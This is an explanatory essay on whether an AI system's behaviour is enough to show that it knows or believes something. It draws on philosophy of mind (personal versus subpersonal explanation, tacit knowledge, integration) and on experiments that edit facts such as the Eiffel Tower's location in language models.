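# Whether behaviour is enough to say that an AI system knows or believes something

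## What it means to say that an AI system knows something

Large language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text after training on a very large body of writing. People often say that these systems know things, such as that Paris is the capital of France, usually because the systems give the right answers. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether right answers are enough, partly because they disagree about what knowledge and belief are, and partly because they use "knows" for several different claims.

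A model might answer "Paris" when a user asks where the Eiffel Tower is. It might give the same answer when the user asks which city to visit to climb the tower, and again when the user types the unfinished sentence "The tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built stands in". *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) discusses a very similar example.

An observer might make three kinds of claim about an AI system that correctly answers questions about where the Eiffel Tower is. The first is only that the outputs are correct, which is a claim about text that anyone can check with a map. The second, stronger claim is that the system knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. This is a whole-system ascription, which philosophers place at the personal level. It attributes knowledge to the system as a whole, just as we say that a person, rather than a region of their brain, knows where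 the tower is. The third is that some part of the system represents the tower's location and that this part explains why the answers are correct. This is a subsystem explanation, at what philosophers call the subpersonal level.

A sign reading "Eiffel Tower, Paris" gives the correct location without knowing anything. A network could also store the tower's location in its layers and still print "Rome" in response to an odd question.

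### The parts of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the computation again. The computation passes through a stack of layers, and numbers called weights determine what each layer does to its input. Developers set the weights during training by repeatedly adjusting them to improve the model's predictions, and the weights then stay fixed in ordinary use. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes for a particular input, so they change with every prompt. If a model retains the tower's location between conversations, the weights must store it. For that stored location to help produce an answer, it must affect the activations that lead to the answer.

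*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two stages of training. Pretraining, often on trillions of words, produces a base model that continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Posttraining uses sample conversations and human rankings of the model's replies to turn it into the assistant that people talk to. Developers may then connect the assistant to a search engine, a memory or other programs. "The system" can therefore mean the trained network, the assistant, or the assistant together with its tools, and these can differ in what they get right. An assistant that looks up the tower on the web may answer correctly even if its weights contain no information about it.

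### Belief and knowledge

Belief and knowledge, like desire, are propositional attitudes, which means they are directed at a proposition. A proposition is something true or false, and English usually introduces it with "that". Different sentences can express the same proposition, as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "Paris is where the Eiffel Tower stands" do. If a system's answer changes with the phrasing, there is less reason to think it has an attitude to the proposition and more reason to think it is reacting to particular words.

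Some philosophers accept that a model's outputs can be correct but deny that it knows or believes what they state. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that, since developers train these models from start to finish to predict tokens, any implicit beliefs the models have concern statistical correlations between tokens. On that view, the model in the example has at most something like a belief that the token "Paris" tends to follow certain other tokens, not a belief about a tower. Millière and Buckner warn against a related inference, which they call the redescription fallacy. It consists in concluding that a model only predicts tokens because token prediction was its goal in pretraining. A training goal does not fully describe what the trained system does, and posttraining adds other goals. The warning seems right, and it undermines a quick argument for the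 sceptical conclusion, but it does not establish what a given model has learned.

Someone can believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but nobody can know it, because it is false. Being right is not enough for knowledge, though. A small model that gives "Paris" as the location of every landmark would be right about the Eiffel Tower, but its answer would be no better than a lucky guess, since it would also place the Brandenburg Gate in Paris. Philosophers have traditionally tried to exclude luck by requiring a justification as well, and Budding notes that knowledge is closely associated with justified true belief.

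Luck of this sort can stay hidden for a long time. Budding recounts a 2019 case in which Lapuschkin and colleagues examined an image classifier that labelled photographs of horses correctly by detecting a watermark that all the horse photographs in the training set happened to carry. The test photographs came from the same dataset, so the classifier scored well.

On the traditional view, knowing something requires believing it, and the belief must be true and not just a lucky guess. If a system says that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, a tester can check whether that is true without examining the system. Luck is harder to rule out because it depends on how the system arrived at the answer, but asking where the Brandenburg Gate is can help show whether the system says "Paris" for every landmark. Most of the philosophical dispute about AI systems is over belief, because on this view a system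 without beliefs has no knowledge, however accurate its answers are. AI researchers often use "knowledge" in a weaker sense, such as giving the same correct answer when a question is reworded.

### Behavioural and internal evidence

Behavioural evidence is evidence from what a system outputs or does in given circumstances, not from its weights or activations. It includes answers to questions, and also actions such as running searches, changing files and making purchases. Suppose a user asks an assistant with access to a booking site to arrange a trip to see the Eiffel Tower, and the assistant writes that the tower is in Paris but then buys a ticket to Rome. Both the sentence and the purchase are behavioural evidence, and many people would give the purchase more weight.

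Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, build a test on this wider idea of behaviour. In one of their settings, the model reads a patient's details, estimates the chance of chronic kidney disease and decides whether the patient should be tested for it. They make sixteen requests for each patient, three for a probability estimate and thirteen for decisions, including whether to take bets with stated payoffs. They infer a single number from some of the responses, read it as a degree of belief, and check whether it predicts the other responses. A model that gives an event a 60 per cent chance but refuses a 2:1 bet on it looks incoherent, which its probability statements alone would not reveal.

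A system's reports about itself, such as "Yes, I know where it is", are also behaviour. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats these self-reports as weak evidence.

Internal evidence comes from reading or changing a model's weights or activations. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) altered the weights of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They then compared the model's processing before and after the edit, using a second network that breaks activations into more readable components. A component that responds to text such as "Grand Palais at Paris" dropped out after the edit, and one that responds to phrases like "in Rome, Italy" appeared. The model's answers alone could not have revealed these changes. This evidence also has a weakness, because the second network only approximates the model, and the approximation became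 worse on the edited fact.

Millière and Buckner set out the conditions that philosophers usually require before they count such a component as a representation. The internal state must carry information about the thing it represents, and the system must use that information in producing its output. It must also be possible for the state to be wrong, which rules out a state that is merely an effect of the input. A pattern that accompanied every mention of the Eiffel Tower but made no difference to any answer would not qualify, because the system would never use the information it carried.

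### The question in two halves

Is behavioural evidence enough for a whole-system ascription? If a system answers, infers and acts like someone who knows where the tower is, does it follow that the system knows this, or at least believes it? And is behavioural evidence ever enough for a subsystem explanation, a claim about the part of the system that produces the answers?

Saying that an AI system knows something does not commit anyone to saying that its parts know it. Smolin and Wilder quote a formulation of interpretationism, which holds that a system has certain beliefs if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well. On this view, enough of the right behaviour is all that belief requires. Other theories also require something inside the system, and Smolin and Wilder leave open whether belief needs a particular kind of internal state.

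The claim about parts is hard to establish from behaviour because different internal mechanisms can produce the same outputs. Budding contrasts two networks that complete the same sentences about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". One uses a single mechanism for every wording, while the other has memorised each sentence separately with its ending. An untried wording might expose the memorising network, because it has no stored ending for a new sentence. The main question is whether such tests could ever establish what the mechanism is, or whether some rival mechanism would always have passed them too.

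### Correcting an error

The difference matters in practice when an engineer wants to correct a fact that a model gets wrong. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) compared several ways of changing a single fact in GPT-2 XL, an early model with 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced true facts with false ones, so that the model could not have learned the new answer in its original training. Their method, ROME, calculates a small change to the weights of one middle layer. Fine-tuning, the usual alternative, trains the model further on the new fact, and a constrained version limits how much any weight can change.

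They scored each method on the edited sentence, on rewordings of it, and on neighbouring subjects that the edit should not affect. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the neighbours are other things that are in Paris. The first two columns give the percentage of cases in which the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The last column gives the percentage in which the old, correct answer still had the higher probability for a neighbour.

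| Method | Edited sentence | Rewordings | Neighbours left intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

An engineer who used constrained fine-tuning and tested only the edited sentence would see almost perfect success and take the correct output as proof that the stored fact had changed. But on about half of the rewordings, the model still ranked the old answer above the new one. Ordinary fine-tuning does better on rewordings but also alters related facts, so an edit to the Eiffel Tower's location might also change the model's answer about where the Louvre is.

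A change to one part of a model also doesn't establish that the whole system has changed its belief. ROME changed one layer, and the model gave the new answer to nearly all the rewordings. Yet Meng and colleagues report that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the same statement with Seattle first, so changing both takes two edits. A model with an edited Eiffel Tower might therefore say that the tower is in Rome and still name it when someone asks for a famous landmark in Paris. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) includes a sample pair of passages with a similar conflict in its instructions for human raters. One passage puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the other describes the Champ de Mars as a place in Paris near the Eiffel Tower. The pair is an illustration, not a measured result, but a reader who saw both passages would hesitate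 to say that their source believes the tower is in Rome.

Successfully editing a fact in a network does not prove that the fact was stored where the engineer made the edit. Budding cites a 2023 replication by Hase and colleagues in which edits at other locations worked about as well.

A traveller deciding whether to trust the assistant's answer mainly needs to know whether the assistant is reliable about where monuments are. An engineer trying to fix a wrong answer also needs to know whether it came from the assistant's weights or from a web search, because no change to the weights will remove an error that comes from a faulty web page.

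### Consciousness

Whether an AI system is conscious is a separate question from whether it knows or believes something, unless a theory of belief requires consciousness. Some theories do, because they treat phenomenal dispositions, which are tendencies to have certain experiences, as part of a belief. For instance, someone who believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris would feel surprised to find it in Rome. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) questions whether there is good reason to include such dispositions in an account of belief. If they do belong there, a system's behaviour could show that it has the full belief only if it also showed that the system has experiences. That would be hard to establish for present systems. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious.

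## Ascribing knowledge to a whole agent and explaining it by its parts

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the contrast between personal and subpersonal levels in his 1969 book *Content and Consciousness*. His example was pain. Suppose a woman touches a hot pan and pulls her hand away. We can explain what she did by saying that she was in pain, that she knew which part of her hurt, and that this made her react. Dennett thought we can explain nothing further in the everyday vocabulary we use for people. Anyone who wants a different kind of explanation has to stop talking about the woman and her sensations and start talking about her nervous system, where some nerves carry signals from the skin and others to the muscles. Dennett adds that someone who makes this switch also stops talking about pain, in a passage that Hornsby (2000) defends in *Personal and sub-personal*.

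The same contrast applies to knowledge. We can explain why a woman tells a tourist that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris by saying that she knows where it is and wants to help. A neuroscientist could instead explain her answer by describing what happens in parts of her brain after she hears the question, without referring to the woman as a whole.

### Two readings of the distinction

Philosophers disagree about what separates these explanations. Drayson (2012), in *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*, thinks they differ mainly in whether they concern a whole or its parts. She starts with two ways of explaining a broken window. Saying that somebody threw a stone at it is a horizontal explanation, because it cites an earlier event. Explaining why the glass shattered in a particular way by describing its molecular structure is a vertical explanation, because it cites the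 glass's components. Everyday explanations of what people do are horizontal and cite the beliefs and desires of a whole person. Subpersonal explanations are vertical and explain a capacity, such as the ability to learn a language, by what the person's parts do. Drayson counts both as psychological, because scientists also describe the parts in psychological terms, such as evaluating or remembering information.

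Hornsby and John McDowell draw the line between rational and causal explanation instead. McDowell holds that beliefs and desires belong in explanations that make something intelligible by showing that it is roughly as it rationally ought to be. If you want to go to Westminster and think a certain bus goes there, it makes sense to get on it. A complete and accurate description of your neurons might not show that getting on the bus was sensible.

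Hornsby accepts that subpersonal accounts are about parts of persons, but she denies that the distinction between personal and subpersonal is only one between wholes and parts. She compares a person with a mass of gas. The gas laws relate the gas's pressure, volume and temperature, and physicists explain those laws by the motion of its molecules. This explains a whole by its parts, but neither the gas nor its molecules have reasons for anything. She thinks people are different because nothing about their parts can also explain what their reasons explain.

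Hornsby's main argument depends on what a part of a brain could know. Suppose someone moves her hand because she is trying to wave, and a philosopher says that her trying was an event in a bit of her brain. It is hard to see how that bit of brain could move the hand directly, given the distance between them. To move it indirectly, as a rational agent moves one thing by means of another, it would have to know how the one affects the other, and bits of brain have no such knowledge. Hornsby concludes that we can understand how trying leads to movement only by looking at the person. She expects her opponents to reply that they never ascribed an agent's powers to a bit of brain, and this seems a good reply. A neuron can help to move a hand without knowing how hands work, just as a thermostat can start a boiler without knowing how boilers work. Her argument works better against people who describe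 one part of the brain as if it were doing the trying.

Hornsby thinks brain science still has plenty to explain, such as how people are able to move their arms or recognise faces. She refers to McDowell's contrast between what enables a fact about a person and what constitutes it. If the same contrast holds for language models, an engineer who found where a network stores the Eiffel Tower's location would have learned what enables the system to answer, but not what its knowledge consists in, if it has any.

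Drayson, in *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, doubts that Dennett meant anything like this. Dennett's own example is pain, which is not a belief or a desire and so does not fit a restriction to reasons. Dennett also introduced the word "subpersonal" to defend psychologists who ascribed mental states to parts of people, whereas McDowell and Hornsby think mental terms correctly apply only to whole people.

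*Personal and Subpersonal Explanation* (2026) argues, against Drayson, that *Content and Consciousness* supports both readings. In the book, Dennett treats pain as something that only explanations of whole persons can mention. But he also writes that a reason is my real reason for doing something only if the information processing that caused my action included an event with the content of that reason. And he proposes replacing the ordinary word "aware" with two technical terms that apply to whole persons or systems but have criteria that concern their parts. One of them applies only if a part responsible for language can report the experience.

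Suppose someone avoids a restaurant and has two good reasons to, its prices and its owner. Her behaviour might fit either. On Dennett's account of reasons, her real reason is the one that figured in the processing, so a claim about her as a whole depends on a fact about what happened inside her. If knowing something also depends on such internal facts, a system's correct behaviour might not settle whether it knows something, even though the claim is about the whole system and not any of its parts.

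### Explaining a capacity by simpler capacities

In 1974 the British psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch published a model of working memory, the capacity to keep information in mind while using it. People need this capacity to do mental arithmetic or follow directions. Drayson (2024), in *Personal/Subpersonal Distinction*, describes how the model divides it among three components. The phonological loop stores and rehearses speech-like sounds, the visuospatial sketchpad handles visual information and movement in space, and the central executive coordinates these two and separates relevant information from irrelevant.

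If someone tells you to take the second left after the church and look for a blue door, then on this model the loop repeats the words, the sketchpad holds an image of the route, and the executive stops the song playing in a nearby shop from distracting you. Each component contributes something, but only you follow the directions.

Philosophers call this method functional analysis or decomposition. It seems to invite an old objection, which Drayson traces to Gilbert Ryle's 1949 worry about regress. If we explain how a person thinks by supposing there is a thinker in her head, we then have to explain how that thinker thinks, and so on without end. Psychologists call such an inner agent a homunculus, from the Latin for "little man".

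The psychologist Fred Attneave answered the objection in 1961. An inner agent is useless as an explanation only if it has the same capacity we wanted to explain. A team of inner agents explains something if each has a narrower and easier job than the person's. We can then break each job down again. In the working memory model, the phonological loop divides into an acoustic store and a process that rehearses its contents, and the sketchpad divides in a similar way. Eventually the jobs become so simple that biology or mechanics can explain them, and we no longer need words like "rehearse".

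In Dennett's example, a programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English divides the problem into recognising questions, telling subjects from predicates and ignoring irrelevant ways of parsing a sentence. She then divides each of these tasks again until the remaining ones are obviously mechanical.

The answer to the regress objection works only if someone carries out the later steps. In Baddeley and Hitch's model, the central executive is the hard part to explain, because telling relevant information from irrelevant takes a good deal of intelligence. If we couldn't say anything about how it does this, the executive would be the kind of homunculus that explains nothing.

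We explain what people do by what they know and want, while scientists explain cognition by processes in the brain. A successful decomposition still leaves open how these two kinds of explanation are related. José Bermúdez named this the interface problem in 2005.

One answer is decomposition, in which the capacities of the parts combine to produce the capacity of the person. Another comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that thinking consists of rule-governed steps between symbols in the brain, much as a computer operates on ones and zeros. On his view, personal explanations mirror subpersonal ones, because when someone reasons from one belief to another, there is a matching step from one internal symbol to another. Other philosophers would explain the person directly by her neurons and treat beliefs as patterns that emerge from neural activity. McDowell and Hornsby don't expect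 a scientific answer, because they think that no mechanism can explain in the way a reason does.

These answers differ on what we should expect to find inside a system that knows where the Eiffel Tower is. If Fodor is right about beliefs, some internal state should have the content that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. If decomposition is the right answer, the system might have such a state, or it might have many parts that each do a small job, none of which has that content.

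Drayson (2012) warns against inferring two kinds of state from two kinds of explanation. On Fodor's theory, to have a belief is to stand in a computational relation to an internal representation, so the everyday explanation and the scientific one refer to the same thing. Others deny that a belief is an internal item. Drayson quotes Timothy Williamson's remark that "subjects are in mental states, not vice versa". On this view, knowing where the tower is resembles being married, which is a fact about a person but not something inside her.

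### Whether a part can know something

Neuroscientists often write as if parts of people could know things. The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker object to this in their 2003 book *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience*. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, their targets include Colin Blakemore, who writes that the brain knows things, and Francis Crick, who writes that it believes things. Bennett and Hacker call this the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. The mistake is to ascribe to a part something that makes sense only of the whole. Drayson illustrates this with water, which is wet although its hydrogen and oxygen atoms are not.

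Bennett and Hacker argue that it makes no sense either to say or to deny that a brain knows something, because words like "know" apply only to whole living animals. They draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote that only a living human being, and what resembles or behaves like one, can see or be blind, or be conscious or unconscious. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, Bennett and Hacker (2006) say that they were clarifying the concepts neuroscientists use rather than offering a rival theory. An experiment could not refute them, since its results would be described in the same words whose meaning is in dispute.

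Dennett replied that parts of our brains turn out to do things that are "strikingly like guessing, deciding, believing, jumping to conclusions". He thought the likeness close enough to extend the ordinary words to what these parts do. This wider use is justified because it helps psychologists explain what people can do. Drayson adds that Wittgenstein's remark also covers whatever behaves like a human being, so anyone who finds that a part behaves that way can appeal to the remark too.

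Both sides can accept that we can't infer that a part knows something just because the whole does. They disagree about whether there could ever be independent grounds for saying that a part knows something. A wall and its bricks are both heavy, for example, but we find out that the bricks are heavy by weighing them. Dennett treats "believes" like "heavy", as a word that can apply to parts as well as wholes, and it is hard to see why past usage should rule that out in advance. But a part may resemble a person who knows something only to a degree. A component that stores the Eiffel Tower's location and supplies it when asked is like a person who knows where the tower is in that one respect, but it does not wonder whether it is right or plan a trip.

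*The Nonsense View*, a book chapter on the dispute, argues that Bennett and Hacker's criticism fails by its own standards. It also reports that neuroscientists who know of the criticism do not accept it. This is a problem for an argument based on the rules for using words, because those scientists are competent speakers. Bennett and Hacker could answer that competent speakers can be confused, but they would then need to explain how to tell a confusion from a new use. *Behind the Mereological Fallacy* (2012) argues that although brains are parts of human bodies, it isn't clear that they are parts of persons, so the mistake Bennett and Hacker describe may not be about parts and wholes. The paper keeps their objection but restates it in other terms.

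An engineer can avoid some of the trouble by saying that a layer of a network stores a location, instead of saying that the layer knows it. That would not entirely satisfy Bennett and Hacker, who also object when David Marr writes that the brain represents information. But an engineer who stretches a word like "represents" is much less likely to mislead readers if she says exactly what she means by it, for instance by pointing to the conditions that Millière and Buckner set out.

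We also can't infer that a whole agent knows something just because one of its parts has the information. Dennett points out that some stages of the visual system must have access to information about the inner ear and rapid eye movements, although we ourselves do not. Your visual system may register a tiny movement of your eye, but we wouldn't say that you know about it.

### What makes a state belong to the whole

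Information that only a part has must therefore differ in some way from information that the person has. Drayson's 2024 article discusses several ways to distinguish the two.

We could say that a state belongs to the person if that is how people ordinarily talk. For example, most people have never thought or said that oranges are not green, but we would readily say that they believe it. Following usage gives a plausible answer here, but it doesn't explain why the answer is right. Drayson notes that it is more common to treat our usage as tracking some feature of the world. Usage helps even less with new cases. People already say that chatbots know things, and the dispute is over whether it is correct to say so.

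Perhaps we call a belief a person's own when she is consciously aware of it. The belief about oranges counts against this, since people have it without ever having reflected on it. A defender could require only that the belief could become conscious. If you ask someone whether oranges are green, she will say no at once, and she may then be aware of believing that they aren't.

Drayson's other case is harder for the defender. English speakers say "cute old purple house", not "purple old cute house". Most of them can order adjectives correctly without being aware that they have this ability, and few could state the rule. The ability still seems to belong to the speaker, not just to some part of her brain. However, she can have it without believing any rule about adjectives. It also doesn't settle whether she knows the rule tacitly, which depends on what causes her to speak as she does.

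That leaves integration, the degree to which information is available to many of a system's inferences, statements and actions. Someone who believes that oranges are not green will leave the oranges in the bowl when asked for only green fruit. Someone who can order adjectives does so consistently when she speaks. Judging by integration gives the right answer in both cases, without requiring either person to have reflected on anything.

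Integration is a matter of degree, and philosophers have not agreed on how much of it a state needs to belong to a person, or on which behaviour counts. Drayson discusses people who sincerely defend anti-racist views but sort words and pictures in line with racial stereotypes when tested. The bias is theirs if a state only has to guide a person's behaviour to belong to her, but not if she must be able to find it by introspection and endorse it.

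A 2006 experiment by Jiang and colleagues raises a similar problem. They showed nude images to one of each participant's eyes while rapidly changing patterns in the other eye kept the images out of consciousness. The participants reported seeing no nudes, but their attention seemed to go to male or female images according to their own preferences. One can say that they perceived the images without being aware of it, or that only part of their visual system responded, in something like a reflex. Drayson suggests that this dispute may really be about what it takes for a state to belong to the person, rather than about perception. More data of the same kind would probably not settle it.

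In 1978 the philosopher Stephen Stich distinguished beliefs from what he called subdoxastic states, which are internal states that help to explain what we do but fall short of being beliefs. Early vision is one of his examples. The visual system detects the edge of a table from differences in the light that reaches the eye. Psychologists ascribe information about light intensity to the states involved, but the person can't report that information or use it in her reasoning. Another example is the internal grammar that Noam Chomsky ascribed to speakers. Beliefs, by contrast, form what Stich called a "consciously accessible, inferentially integrated cognitive subsystem".

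People often call Stich's subdoxastic states "subpersonal", and Drayson shows that this causes confusion. In Dennett's sense, a subpersonal theory is any theory that explains a person by her subsystems. Stich thinks such a theory will mention beliefs as well as subdoxastic states, since he takes beliefs to be states of a subsystem. According to Drayson, Bermúdez confuses the two senses when he argues that Fodor's theory cannot explain how we evaluate our own thoughts because it is about subpersonal states, which are cut off from conscious reasoning. The conclusion does not follow, because Fodor's theory is subpersonal only in Dennett's sense, and only subdoxastic states are cut off in this way. It would be the same mistake to argue that a language model has no beliefs because researchers have explained its answers by its internal states. Anyone arguing this would also have to show that those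 states are isolated.

The British philosopher Gareth Evans gave an example of an isolated state in 1981. A rat that has fallen ill after eating a certain food will avoid that food afterwards. The state that keeps the rat from eating the food does nothing else, though someone might call it a belief that the food is poisonous. A person who believes the food is poisonous can use her belief for many ends. Depending on what else she wants and believes, she might warn a friend, feed the food to an enemy or, if she wanted to die, eat it herself. Evans thought a state must be able to serve many different projects in this way to be a belief.

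The rat and the person both leave the food alone, so someone who watched only what they ate would see no difference between them. The difference appears when their aims change. If the rat began to use the food against rivals, we would have a reason to think that it had more than an aversion. We would need experiments to find out whether real rats are as limited as the one in the example. Researchers can test language models in a similar way, by checking whether a fact that appears in a model's answers also guides its inferences and actions.

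Integration seems the best of these criteria, because it explains the case of the oranges and shows what the rat lacks. But Drayson and Stich mean slightly different things by it. Drayson describes a capacity as integrated into a person's behaviour, and enough varied behaviour could establish that. Stich describes beliefs as belonging to an integrated subsystem, which is a claim about how the mind is built. A system that gave suitable responses in every situation, but produced each one by a separate mechanism, would satisfy Drayson's description but not Stich's.

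Stich also describes beliefs as consciously accessible, and a state might be integrated without being accessible in this way. If current language models are not conscious, as most philosophers who study them seem to think, then nothing in them meets his full description of a belief. Someone who thinks that integration is enough would need to look at what the models do, and perhaps at how they do it, to tell whether they have beliefs.

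### Persons and artificial systems

"Personal level" is an odd phrase to use of a computer program. Drayson distinguishes two ideas of a person. On the more demanding one, a person is a rational, reflective agent whom we can hold responsible for her actions. Personal explanations then do not seem to apply to artificial systems, infants or nonhuman animals. Most cognitive scientists have a much less demanding idea, on which a person is an individual or a cognitive system taken as a whole. They are willing to ascribe linguistic competence to an AI system, or personality traits to a rat.

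Hornsby's view is closer to the demanding idea, since she ties the personal level to agents who act for reasons. She suggests that animals may need a separate distinction, between explanations of the animal and explanations of its parts. Dennett came to hold a much more permissive view, that we can treat anything as a rational agent if doing so is useful, whether it is a person, a chess computer or a thermostat. Hornsby objects that he no longer takes the personal level seriously, because on this view people have beliefs only in the sense that thermostats do. Her objection is a reason to think that having a belief takes more than being usefully treated as a rational agent, but not that only responsible agents can have beliefs.

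The demanding sense of "person" suits questions such as whom to blame for an accident, where it matters whether someone could reflect on what she was doing. But a two-year-old who goes straight to the cupboard where she left her toy surely knows where it is, even though we don't hold her responsible for very much. If she can know this without being a person in the demanding sense, then the fact that an AI system is not one does not show that it knows nothing.

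The undemanding idea doesn't show that any AI system knows anything either, since a thermostat can also be considered as a whole. But it lets us ask about a language model what we would ask about the child. She can go to the cupboard, tell her father where the toy is and look surprised when it is gone, and we can ask whether any of the model's behaviour is coherent in a similar way.

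## Tacit knowledge as a claim about internal causes

In the 1960s the American linguist Noam Chomsky claimed that speakers know the grammar of their language, including rules such as the one for ordering adjectives. He also claimed that they are born knowing a universal grammar, a set of principles common to all human languages. Philosophers call this knowledge tacit because speakers can't state it or bring it to mind.

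A sceptic could say that the rules only describe what speakers do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* compares a speaker with a cyclist going round a corner. A complicated set of equations describes her movements correctly, but she doesn't need to know the equations to keep her balance. Anyone who thinks speakers differ from the cyclist has to explain why.

### Two grammars for the same sentences

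The American philosopher W. V. Quine made this harder with a story about Danish schoolboys. One school teaches English from an old-fashioned grammar based on Latin, and another uses a modern grammar by the linguist Otto Jespersen. The two grammars allow exactly the same sentences, and all the boys end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit what every boy says, but each guides only the boys who learned from it.

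Quine asked what could make one grammar rather than another the one that guides a speaker, when both allow the same sentences. If a boy was taught a grammar at school, we can tell which one guides him by finding out which school he went to. But a child who picks up English at home has no textbook, and nothing she says will favour either grammar.

Jerry Fodor proposed in 1968 that we can infer like causes from like effects. On his view, if the machine that best simulates a person's behaviour does so by following certain instructions, the person tacitly knows those instructions. Quine's story counts against this inference, because the boys' similar English has different causes. An engineer could also build two machines, one for each grammar, that produce the same sentences.

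Budding follows the philosopher Martin Davies in distinguishing three ways a system can be related to a rule. A system conforms to a rule if its outputs match the rule, whatever the reason. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might conform both to "pointy ears mean cat" and to "slit pupils mean cat". Testing the network on a picture of a floppy-eared dog with slit pupils would show which rule fits its outputs better, but this would only improve our description of its behaviour.

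A system represents a rule explicitly if it contains a statement of the rule and uses that statement to produce its outputs. For example, a question-answering program might look up "Paris is the capital of France" in a database.

Tacit knowledge of a rule falls between storing a statement of the rule and merely producing outputs that fit it. A system with tacit knowledge contains no such statement, but some mechanism inside it carries out the rule and causes the outputs that fit. An observer can't read the rule off the system and has to use experiments to work out what its internal parts do.

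### Evans's language of a hundred sentences

Gareth Evans offered an answer to Quine's kind of question in 1981. He used a very small language with ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence joins one name to one predicate, as in "Anna is tall", so the language has 10 × 10 = 100 sentences. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a philosopher's blog post, describes three theories of what these sentences mean:

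- The list theory has 100 axioms, one for each sentence.
- The word theory has ten axioms for the names, ten for the predicates, and one that says how to combine a name with a predicate.
- A variant of the word theory has only 20 axioms, because it builds the combining rule into the axioms for the predicates.

All three give the same meanings to the same 100 sentences, so a speaker who understands every sentence conforms to all of them.

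Evans proposed that to know a theory tacitly is to have a set of dispositions, one for each expression that has its own axiom. Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?*, explains that on this view a good theory must reflect the causal structure of the physical states, presumably in the brain, that make up these dispositions. The list theory is true of a speaker who has a separate state for each sentence, while the word theory is true of a speaker who has a state for "Anna" that helps her understand every sentence about Anna.

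Suppose an injury destroys one of the internal states behind a speaker's understanding. A speaker who learned each sentence separately loses one sentence and still understands the other 99. A speaker who has a state for each name and each predicate loses ten sentences if the injury destroys her state for "Anna". If she then loses her state for "is tall", she loses nine more, because she had already lost "Anna is tall". The speakers would also differ in how they learn. If both are uninjured and learn what "Carla is tall" means, where "Carla" is a new name, the first gains one sentence and the second gains ten.

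If a speaker with separate states lost ten sentences at random, all ten would share a name or a predicate only about once in 870 billion cases. One such loss would therefore be very strong evidence against separate states, as long as the injury affected each state independently.

Two theories can fit everything a healthy speaker says and still differ over what she would say after a brain injury. A doctor could find out which theory is right by asking her questions, without looking at her brain. But the doctor would be relying on a change inside the speaker, which Quine's story leaves out.

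Davies showed that the assumption of independence matters. He imagined a speaker who has the list theory and stores its 100 entries in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. The cells depend on two kinds of nutrient, and a failure in the supply can kill a whole row or column. All ten sentences about Anna would then disappear together, although the speaker has no state for the name. Davies attributed this to the cells sharing a supply that is not sensitive to the information they store.

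To exclude such cases, Davies also looked at how speakers revise what they know. Suppose the speaker discovers that "Anna" is the name of a different woman. If she has a state for the name, one correction will change how she understands ten sentences, but if she has the grid, she will have to correct ten cells. Revision can also distinguish the word theory from its variant. Changing a single combining rule would affect all 100 sentences, while changing a rule built into one predicate would affect ten. One theory has 21 axioms and the other 20, and Davies asked in the title of his 1987 paper whether a 5% difference can matter.

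*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* doubts that revision solves the problem, because another odd mechanism might imitate the right pattern of revision. Davies had no full account of what makes a causal process informational, so he couldn't rule this out in general. But the more patterns a mechanism has to imitate, the less odd it looks. If something in the speaker's head made her lose, learn and revise all the sentences about Anna together, it would be hard to say why it wasn't a state for the name "Anna".

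### Davies's conditions for neural networks

In 1990 Davies asked whether neural networks could have tacit knowledge and set three conditions for it. Budding explains them with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin".

The first condition, semantic description, requires the network's inputs and outputs to represent something. The toy network seems to meet it, since its inputs and outputs are words. Its inputs also fall into groups by meaning. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is the main tourist attraction in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, you have to travel to the city of" both concern the fact that the tower is in Paris.

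Causal systematicity, the main condition, requires the network's internal processing to match these groups of sentences. A single mechanism, or causal common factor, should produce "Paris" for all the sentences about the Eiffel Tower, and another should produce "Berlin" for all those about the Brandenburg Gate. A network that had memorised each sentence with its ending would fail this condition. Davies defines systematicity relative to a pattern, so a network can be systematic for one group of sentences but not for another.

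The third condition, syntactic structure, requires inputs with the same meaning to share a property that makes the network process them in the same way. This "syntactic" property is physical, not grammatical. In a vending machine, for example, coins of the same value have the same diameter, and the machine reacts to the diameter. The coin's value is its semantic description, its diameter is the syntactic property, and the slot that admits it is the common factor.

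Davies thought that neural networks fail the third condition. They represent a word as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern varies with context. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee", for example, may differ slightly from the pattern in "a cup of coffee". If no property is common to all the inputs about coffee, Davies argued, nothing ensures that the same mechanism will process them. Without syntactic structure, he concluded, there is no causal systematicity and so no tacit knowledge. This conclusion is hard to accept, because it puts a network that handles new sentences well in the same class as a table that lists every input with its output.

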